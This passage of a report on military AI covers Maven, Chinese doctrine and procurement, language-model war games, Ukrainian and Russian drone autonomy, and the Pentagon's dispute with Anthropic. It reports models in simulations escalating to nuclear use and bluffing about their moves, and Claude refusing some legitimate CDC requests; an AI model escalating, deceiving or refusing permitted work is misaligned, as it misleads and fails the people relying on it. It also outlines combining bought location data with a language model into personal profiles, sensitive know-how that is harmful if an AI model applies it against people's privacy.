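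*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of military AI in Somalia had spared civilians, and reported that civilian harm rose. The United States had also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the rise alone doesn't prove that AI was to blame. The findings do, however, put the burden of proof on supporters of Maven, who often argue that better information will spare civilians.

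### China's plans for "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers divide modern warfare into three stages. Forces gain their advantage from tanks, ships and aircraft in mechanised warfare, and from sensors and networks in "informatized" warfare. In "intelligentized" warfare, AI helps them to understand a battle, choose a response and direct unmanned weapons faster than the enemy can. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) should speed up development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces.

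The white paper openly presents this as competition, accusing the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" and warning that China faced a growing technological gap. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power, the PLA has since adopted a concept called multi-domain precision warfare. The PLA would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in American forces, such as a communications link on which many units depend, and strike them from several directions at once. This is an American reading of Chinese doctrine, and the Pentagon has a budgetary incentive to emphasise the threat, but similar ideas appear in Chinese military journals.

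The PLA is also attracted to software that proposes plans because it doubts its officers' abilities. It last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and its newspapers have long complained of the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Using such software is also risky, because officers who plan poorly may not notice when its proposals are flawed.

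### What Chinese procurement records show

The PLA publishes many of its tenders and contracts, though not the secret ones. CSET found 343 AI-related contracts in records from 2020 and estimated from them that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. For a later study, it collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were private companies and universities rather than the large state arms manufacturers, which supports the American claim that civilian and military AI in China are hard to separate.

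Chinese military researchers began adapting open-weight models before DeepSeek became famous. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had trained a version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues to answer questions about intelligence. In October 2025 Reuters found that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek and only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. An American official had earlier claimed more than 150 references to DeepSeek, but that count included the defence industry as well as the PLA.

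In February 2025 Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Nobody outside the project has shown that the assessments were good. A tender shows that a unit wanted a product and a contract shows that it agreed to pay for one, but neither shows that soldiers use the product or that it works.

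The evidence on drone swarms has the same weakness. In a swarm, an operator sets a general task, and the drones share their positions and divide the work among themselves. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier reportedly controlled more than 200 drones. Beihang University, which has close links to the military, has studied how hawks choose their prey in order to teach drones which opponents to attack first. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so it could probably build large swarms faster than the United States. But the broadcast can't show whether a swarm would keep working while an enemy jams its radio links and shoots at it, conditions that drone crews in Ukraine face every day.

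The PLA is at peace, so it has no public combat record comparable to Maven's in Iran. This doesn't prove that its systems are worse, but confident claims about who leads in military AI rest on comparing an American system used in war with Chinese advertisements and plans.

### War games with language models

In Maven, language models help officers sort information and compare options. Researchers have also tested what such models do when they make the decisions themselves.

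In an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) created eight imaginary countries. In each game, copies of a single model ran all eight for 14 simulated days. Each day every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack) and played each combination ten times. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes without warning, and to build up their arms. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. These models date from 2023 and are now only of historical interest.

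Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study of newer models in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced its own move and then chose its actual one, so it could bluff. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

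At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the rules sometimes made an action more severe than the player intended. No model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost in games with no fixed end, but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

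The same result in 20 of 21 games is unlikely to be luck, but all the games had the same author and similar rules. A player that sees nuclear strikes listed as options next to a score for territory may treat them as ordinary moves. The models had no citizens to lose, no generals who might refuse an order and no allies to consult. They may also have recognised the exercise as a game and played to win. Real leaders have been through many crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon, so the result can't predict what they would do.

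Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison by giving models and 214 national security experts the same game, about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but differed on important details and could be more aggressive. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made little difference to their choices, so they were poor at imitating particular people. The experts knew that nobody would die, so they might choose differently in a real crisis.

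These studies are more useful as a warning about the advice models give. If a deadline can make a cautious model aggressive, an officer who asks for options in a hurry may get different advice from one who asks calmly, without knowing why. Neither the United States nor China has announced a plan to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and their leaders agreed in 2024 that people should keep control of that decision.

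### How much of this rivalry explains

Both governments cite a rival when they explain their programmes. Hicks named China when she announced Replicator, and Chinese officials named the United States in the 2019 white paper. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea first among its reasons for higher spending. Officials have an incentive to cite foreign threats because doing so helps justify spending.

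Pentagon officials often justify particular purchases by reasons other than competition with China. In the Pentagon's $102.5 billion request for technology and autonomy, they mention "adversaries" only when discussing the smallest item, $500 million for the AI strategy's projects. They justify the drones by citing the lessons of recent wars, and the $46 billion for computing partly as a way to save money, because they consider buying chips in separate clusters "fiscally unsustainable". Hegseth's memo describes the military AI race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector, which would continue even if China stopped its own work.

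Project Maven had more than one purpose from the start. The memo that created it in 2017 cited the need to keep an advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", but its first task was to help analysts who had far more drone video from the war against Islamic State than they could watch. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Any large military with that problem would want software to help, whether or not it had a rival.

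Companies also have a financial interest in this competition. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract rose above $1 billion in May 2025, and in March 2026 the Pentagon made the system a permanent programme. It then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network for 2027. This success gives Palantir the money and a motive to keep warning about China, although the Pentagon had a separate reason to support Maven, since it had evidence from its own exercises that the system saved labour.

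China's military spending doesn't look like a panicked response to the United States. Its official defence budget grew by 7.1 or 7.2 percent in each year from 2022 to 2025, which is faster than normal by Wallace's figures but too slow for an arms race. The official figure leaves out some military spending and has no separate line for AI, so AI spending could have risen faster without this being visible. The wave of DeepSeek tenders followed a Chinese company's release of a good free model, not an identifiable American military advance.

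Rivalry probably affects the pace and tone of these programmes more than their existence. Without China as a rival, the Pentagon would still have bought Maven and many drones, but Replicator would have lacked its two-year deadline, and Hegseth would have found it harder to present tests as obstacles in a race. The PLA would still want to make up for its officers' weaknesses if the United States were not a rival, but it would have less reason to design its doctrine around finding gaps in American forces.

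Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller wars speed up competition between great powers by showing them which AI systems work. The war with Iran could have this effect on the United States and China. Chinese planners have seen the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in a day with Maven's help, and they may want a similar system even if they don't know how many of those targets the software found.

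## Drone autonomy in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both have drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots. Each country developed them largely in response to the other's defences, and quickly learned in combat which changes worked. Countries outside the war now study the results, buy the designs and train their own AI on the data.

### How jamming led to on-board guidance

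The most common attack drone in this war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives, which a pilot steers by watching its camera feed. Just Security puts the price at $300 to $400. The way the two armies control these drones has changed in four steps.

1. Pilots at first sent commands and received video by radio.
2. Both armies jammed the radio links by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Pilots moved to other frequencies, and the jammers followed them.
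3. In 2024 Russia began to connect drones to their pilots by fibre-optic cable, a thin glass thread that unwinds in flight and carries no radio signal to jam.
4. Both sides added small computers that recognise a target in the camera picture and steer the drone into it when the signal fails.

Both armies use fibre-optic cables and onboard software as alternative ways to counter jamming. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who once chaired a Ukrainian government committee on AI, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian companies had concentrated on software while Russia had chosen cables, which were simpler and had proved far more effective. Ukraine has since caught up in its use of cables. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) reported in April that 32 percent of Ukrainian drones and 24 percent of Russian ones used them.

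A drone on a cable can fly only as far as its cable reaches, as the American radio station WYSO (2025) explained. An onboard computer works at any distance, so it is more useful for drones that fly far behind the front. According to the newsletter Trench Art, Ukraine put AI guidance into short-range FPV drones on a large scale from 2025 and into longer-range fixed-wing drones from 2026.

### What the software does and what the pilot does

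NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (October 2026) described a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance systems. A pilot flew the drone by hand, selected an old car on the screen and waited for a red flash, which meant the software had locked on. The pilot then let go of the controls. Such software compares each new camera frame with a stored picture of the target, finds the closest match and turns the drone to keep that match in the centre of the view.

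The Fourth Law's system takes over for the last 500 metres, which the drone covers in 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. The Kyiv Independent compared the technique to focus tracking in a digital camera, which has similar weaknesses. A Ukrainian soldier told Euromaidan Press the systems his unit had tested were "raw" and handled moving vehicles badly on uneven ground. The car in the NPR test was moving, but its driver wasn't trying to escape.

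| Method | Who picks the target | Who steers at the end | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio control | Pilot | Pilot | Jamming |
| Fibre-optic cable | Pilot | Pilot | Length of the cable |
| Guidance after a lock | Pilot | Software | Moving or hidden targets |
| Autonomous targeting | Software | Software | Attacks on the wrong target |

An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so a drone that attacks what its pilot has locked on to is not autonomous in this sense. The pilot may still lose the ability to call off the attack, because the software takes over when the signal is likely to fail. Gunners can't call back a shell either, but tracking software, unlike a shell, can switch to a similar vehicle that drives past the intended target.

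Some Russian drones probably do choose their own targets. On 6 July 2026 a cheap fixed-wing drone called a Molniya hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had picked the target with an AI system, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview on a Ukrainian news site. Wreckage is weaker evidence that no operator took part in the attack than it is of what computer the drone carried. Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) reported in early December that Russia had struck Kyiv with drones that guide themselves, and that some Russian designs can find, select and hit targets without an operator.

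In March 2026, *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market*, from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, found that people still made the main decisions in most Ukrainian uses of AI. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, called the current state "task-level autonomy", in which software takes over single jobs such as tracking or navigation.

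Pilots still choose the targets, and the main reason may be military rather than ethical. Valle (2026) wrote in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. Both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so software that recognises a tank can't easily identify which side it belongs to. A pilot usually can, from where the tank is and which way it is going.

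### Hit rates and prices

The most quoted figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which reported that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Developers and officials who supply such figures want orders and foreign support. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* had earlier given 80 percent as the forecast hit rate if the new drones succeeded, so the figure may partly reflect developers' hopes. Crews may also save guided drones for clear targets, which would raise their hit rate even if the software made no difference.

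The hit rate without guidance is also uncertain. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer in a Ukrainian drone unit, reported in 2025 that 43 percent of the unit's flights hit the intended target, or a lower share when counting the flights it had to cancel.

Even so, guidance is probably worth buying because it is cheap. The Fourth Law's basic module costs about $50. The average cost of a hit is the drone's price divided by its hit rate, so if the module raises the price from $350 to $400, it lowers the cost of a hit as long as it raises the hit rate by more than a seventh.

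| | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, middle of the CSIS range | $350 | 15% | $2,333 |
| Guidance, middle of the CSIS range | $400 | 75% | $533 |
| No guidance, Jajcay's unit | $350 | 43% | $814 |
| Guidance, if it added only 7 points to Jajcay's rate | $400 | 50% | $800 |

The guidance module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by a seventh, for example from 43 to just over 49 percent, so the case for guidance doesn't depend on the most optimistic claims. A weapon that already hits 15 percent of the time can become at most 6.7 times better at hitting. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that a large technical advantage "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but he was speaking of military advantage in general.

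### How many drones each side makes

Ukrainian officials give different figures for drone production in 2025. Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said that the armed forces had received 3 million FPV drones that year, almost 2.5 times as many as the year before, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, deputy minister Serhiy Boev gave a total of at least 4 million military drones. The Australian Army Research Centre puts the figure for FPV drones alone at 4.5 million, but also reports that Ukraine used an average of just over 200,000 drones a month in 2025. That is about 2.4 million for the year, which is closer to Shmyhal's figure.

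Boev's plan for 2026 was 7 million drones, but by July the government was speaking of 10 million, as TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) reported. In November Kryzhanivska put the budget at about 30 billion euros for 9 million drones. That averages over 3,300 euros per drone, roughly ten times the price of an FPV drone, so the money must also cover much more expensive aircraft. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) claims a capacity of more than 8 million FPV drones a year, which is the number factories could make with enough funding.

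The best-known figures for Russian drone production come from Ukraine. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's top commander, said in May that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff said this was about 3 million more than in 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, 2026), which implies a little over 4 million that year. Yet TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* cites Ukrainian intelligence estimates of only 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, in a report on a Ukrainian deputy minister's appeal for $60 billion in support and investment. Either estimate could help Ukraine seek funding, because high Russian output makes aid look urgent and low output makes Ukraine look like a good investment.

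Russia's own statistics at least support rapid growth, with drone production 117 percent higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, according to Ukrainian News' *Russia sharply increases drone production* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. An increase from about 4 million to 7.3 million would require growth of roughly 80 percent. But the statistics also cover other drones and related equipment, and the Russian government has reasons to look productive.

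Figures for the share of drones with autonomous guidance are not as good. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS counted about 10,000 AI-guided drones among the nearly 2 million Ukraine bought in 2024, or half a percent. In 2025 the American-German company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 guidance kits, paid for by the Pentagon. That is enough for about 1 percent of the FPV drones in Shmyhal's total, though Ukrainian companies also supplied kits. The Institute for the Study of War, cited in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, judged in 2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. The share has clearly risen since, but the evidence does not support claims that AI now dominates the drone war.

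### How quickly countermeasures appear

The UK government said in June 2025 that drone technology in Ukraine changed every six weeks on average, when it announced an agreement that promised British companies a share in this progress. It didn't define what counted as a change. Six weeks is plausible for a new radio frequency or a software update, but far too short for fibre-optic drones. Two years after Russia introduced them, neither side has an electronic defence against them, so soldiers hang nets over roads.

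Long-range drones have gone through a slower cycle. In November 2026, the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Украина перехватывает до 99% российских ударных дронов, но враг готовит новую угрозу* that Ukraine was shooting down 95 to 99 percent of Russia's ordinary attack drones and that Moscow planned to make up to 3,000 faster, jet-powered ones a month. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia has flown dozens of jet-powered drones by day, when they are easier to shoot down, and that analysts suspect it is using the flights to train and calibrate autonomous systems. If they are right, Russia is giving up some effectiveness now to collect data for later attacks.

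The war is stronger evidence than any speech about an AI race for the prediction that rivalry speeds up deployment, because engineers changed their designs soon after the enemy changed its defences. But Ukraine first put AI in its drones because of Russian jamming, not because it feared a Russian lead in AI. It would have needed the same software against an enemy that had jammers but no AI. The contest looks more like an AI race now that each side also has to worry about the other's autonomous drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

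### Ukraine's data and its allies

Software learns to recognise tanks from pictures in which people have marked them. Photographs from a test range are a poor substitute for pictures of burnt, muddy or half-hidden vehicles taken by a cheap camera during an attack. Ukraine has more of these battlefield pictures than any of its allies, and it has begun to trade access to them for help.

In January 2026 Ukraine opened a "Dataroom", built with Palantir's software, where the country's companies can train and check their algorithms (Gosselin-Malo, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, 2026). In March the defence minister offered battlefield data to allies (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026), and Germany signed up in April. On 24 August Britain agreed to become the first foreign partner in Avengers AI Labs, the Ukrainian defence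 ministry's platform for training military AI. In return, Britain promised Ukraine the support of British universities and technology companies (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*).

Avengers AI Labs holds about 5 million labelled images and video frames. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on them analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The 70 percent figure is hard to interpret because nobody can count the targets that both people and software missed.

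Ukraine limits its partners' access to its training data. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, explains that Ukraine removes identifying details, releases the data after a delay and doesn't let British companies download the data set. However, a company must take its model off the platform to use it on a drone, and the model will retain much of what it learned from the data. Britain invited up to a dozen companies to apply. A source told Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, that Britain might also use the data for decision support, which would extend its use well beyond drones. One of the first British projects uses buried cables as sensors to protect military bases from spies and protesters.

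American companies also want this material. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that Enabled Intelligence would train drone AI on 500,000 hours of video from the war. Ukrainian soldiers use Bumblebee drones from another American company, Swift Beat, which is owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2025 a Ukrainian government agency began inviting foreign manufacturers to send weapons for testing in combat and to receive reports on how they performed.

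### Russia's parts and partners

Russia depends on foreign electronics for its drones. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reports in *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* that Ukrainian military intelligence found 93 foreign-made electronic parts in the jet-powered Geran-5. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. They also report that Russia's Lancet attack drone recognises targets with a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer made for robots and cameras.

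American limits on China's AI chips do not restrict drone autonomy, because a drone needs so little computing power. Nvidia rates its strongest Jetson Orin at 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1,100, less than half that of the H20. Separate sanctions forbid sales of such electronics to Russia, but Russia can easily buy them through third countries because shops all over the world sell them to hobbyists.

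Knowledge moves along the same routes. Iran designed the Shahed, the long-range drone that Russia builds as the Geran. According to Kempkey and colleagues, lessons from its use in Ukraine have gone into weapons that Iran later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to the Russian factory that makes the drones. They could take manufacturing skills home, and export controls cannot reverse that transfer.

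### Lessons in Washington, Beijing and Taipei

The American military has drawn lessons from its enemies as well as from Ukraine. In December 2025 it sent a squadron of LUCAS drones, which are cheap and modelled on Iran's Shahed, to the Middle East. Zelensky has offered Washington Ukraine's experience of shooting down Iranian-type drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New War Plan Shifts to Cheap Mass Drone Production Over Missiles*.

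China can learn from both sides because its factories sell parts to both. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Chinese drone specialists had done technical work on site at a Russian arms manufacturer under Western sanctions. This work gives China some access to combat experience that its own army lacks.

Taiwan's defence ministry announced in 2025 that it would buy nearly 50,000 drones without Chinese parts by 2027. The war's lessons apply only partly to Taiwan. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, many times the range of a typical FPV drone, so small drones could attack troops landing on a beach but not ships leaving Chinese ports. Researchers at CNAS argued in 2024 that Taiwan would also need longer-range drones, which cost far more than $400.

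Foreign armies may also overestimate the effect of drones. An analyst in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributed Ukraine's recent improvement less to better drones than to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery. Training an army in that coordination takes longer than buying 50,000 drones.

### Whether smaller wars push great powers towards autonomy

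Kempkey and colleagues argue that wars like the one in Ukraine could make a war between great powers more likely. They call these "non-great-power" conflicts, a category that includes wars between a great power and a smaller state. In their view, combat speeds up the development and spread of military AI, and rival great powers then compete harder because they have seen the technology work.

Kempkey and colleagues describe the risk of a great-power war as the product of the rate of crises between great powers, the chance that a crisis turns into war, and a multiplier for the effect of smaller wars. A multiplier of 1 means no effect. If smaller wars raised it to 1.2, the risk would be a fifth higher, even if no great power had joined any of them. The 1.2 is only an illustration, because they judge the direction of the effect but don't estimate its size.

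There is strong evidence that wars like this one speed up the development and spread of AI weapons. Kempkey and colleagues consider this close to certain, and note that this war has cut development times from years to months. It is much less certain that these weapons then make war more likely. They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders who think AI favours the attacker may strike first, faster weapons may leave less time to think in a crisis, and arms races have more often led to war when the states were already established rivals, as the United States and China are.

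One objection is that cheap drones may favour the defender. In Ukraine they have inflicted ruinous losses on massed attacks by armoured vehicles, and a country that expects an invasion to fail has less reason to start one. This could reduce the danger even if every army bought more drones. The defender's advantage might not last, since a swarm that could find and destroy air defences by itself would help an attacker. Kempkey and colleagues also cite a 2026 RAND study which suggests that cheaper autonomous weapons would favour countries able to make them in huge numbers. That would help China whether it was attacking or defending.

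Kempkey and colleagues also concede that much of the spending on autonomous weapons may have little to do with any particular war. Israel was selling a drone that found and attacked radars by itself in the 1990s, and the Pentagon adopted its first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. Replicator was meant to offset China's larger forces. The war's effect is easier to see in the kind of weapon armies now want. Before 2022, few generals would have asked for hundreds of thousands of disposable aircraft costing a few hundred dollars each. Jamming has also given armies a practical reason to want those aircraft to fly the last stretch without an operator's control.

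## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the armed forces use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Two courts have since disagreed about that decision.

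### The contract and its two limits

The fullest account is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon.

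The terms for the military's version of Claude were looser than those for the ordinary one. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a use that broke these terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy required a similar clause in all the department's AI contracts.

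Mistrust then grew over a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's side of the talks, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

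### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger or as essential. It could be both, since a tool's failure is most dangerous to an army that depends on it, but Lin later took the combination of threats as a sign that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage.

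Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as writing advertisements.

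The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning the letter arrived, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of an agreement: "I think we are very close here."

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. In July the Air Force told its contractors to remove them by the same date. It reversed that instruction about a month later, but the designation stayed in place.

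### The Pentagon's argument

Elected officials make the rules for war and surveillance, and courts can enforce those rules, but voters don't choose the board of a software company. If every supplier could add its own conditions, an operation might depend on the conflicting policies of a model developer, a cloud company and a satellite operator. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. By that account, it was refusing to let a contractor set military policy, regardless of what the policy was.

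Another argument for the Pentagon's position is that the model might not be usable when the military urgently needs it. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. A commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone. A model can also refuse requests when nobody intends it to. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the government's public health agency. Anthropic worked to fix the problem and Lin found no sign of malice, but a similar refusal in battle could get people killed.

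In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". But Thayer objects to a vendor supplying software for critical missions while keeping control over its lawful uses, because the military then can't be certain what the software will do.

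Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. Michael told CBS News that the military had to prepare for what China was doing, an argument that follows the logic of the security dilemma.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. Its models make mistakes that their developers can't fully predict, and a mistake by a weapon that needs no human approval may kill people before anyone notices. In an email on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess the military's expertise. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

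"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main rule is a Pentagon directive calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Pentagon can rewrite. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses therefore also agrees to uses the Pentagon may make lawful later.

The reliability argument is strong for weapons but doesn't fully justify Anthropic's second refusal, on surveillance, where part of the worry is that Claude might be very good at the work. That refusal rests mostly on a judgement about what governments should be able to do to citizens. Elected officials would normally make that judgement, but Anthropic argues that they haven't, because Congress wrote the relevant laws before AI could do this work. It told the Pentagon that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans."

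### How bought data becomes a profile

Companies called data brokers collect and sell records about people, and their customers include government agencies. These records could be combined into a profile of a person.

1. An agency buys location records that phone apps have collected. Each record has a time, a place and an advertising number instead of a name.
2. Software finds where each phone spends its nights and its working days. Property and employment records then suggest whose phone it is. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points in space and time were enough to single out 95 percent of 1.5 million phone users.
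3. The software adds other records that share the person's name, address or email, such as purchases, web browsing, number-plate sightings and public posts.
4. A language model reads the collection, writes a summary and answers questions about it. An official could ask which people at a certain protest had also visited a certain church, and who their regular companions were.

Every record in this collection may be legal to buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the decision covered data that anyone can buy. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate did not pass it.

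Brokers sold this data long before language models existed, but analysts had to interpret it. If an analyst needed one working day for each profile, a million profiles a year would take about 4,000 analysts. The need for that labour limited surveillance without legislation, and AI removes most of it. AI can also attach one person's records to another person, for example when a couple share a phone plan.

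Bought data seems to have been one of the main issues in the negotiations. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered near the end to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing "bulk acquired data". This is one side's account, written in anger, and Amodei later apologised for the memo's tone. If it is accurate, the two sides disagreed less about the words "mass surveillance" than about whether they covered the analysis of bought data.

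### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March. The federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that hears cases under the second law, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges, who weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in the military's supply of AI during a war.

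| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
| Conduct the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", as the majority read it |
| Free speech | Government retaliated against criticism | Government acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Permissible, given the urgency |
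| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. By August the government had backed away from that claim. Anthropic had shown that it can't reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government still didn't trust Anthropic, which Lin traced to the company's public criticism. Michael had complained in the memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin found no discussion of a supply chain risk before the quarrel became public. The Pentagon replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused without saying anything publicly.

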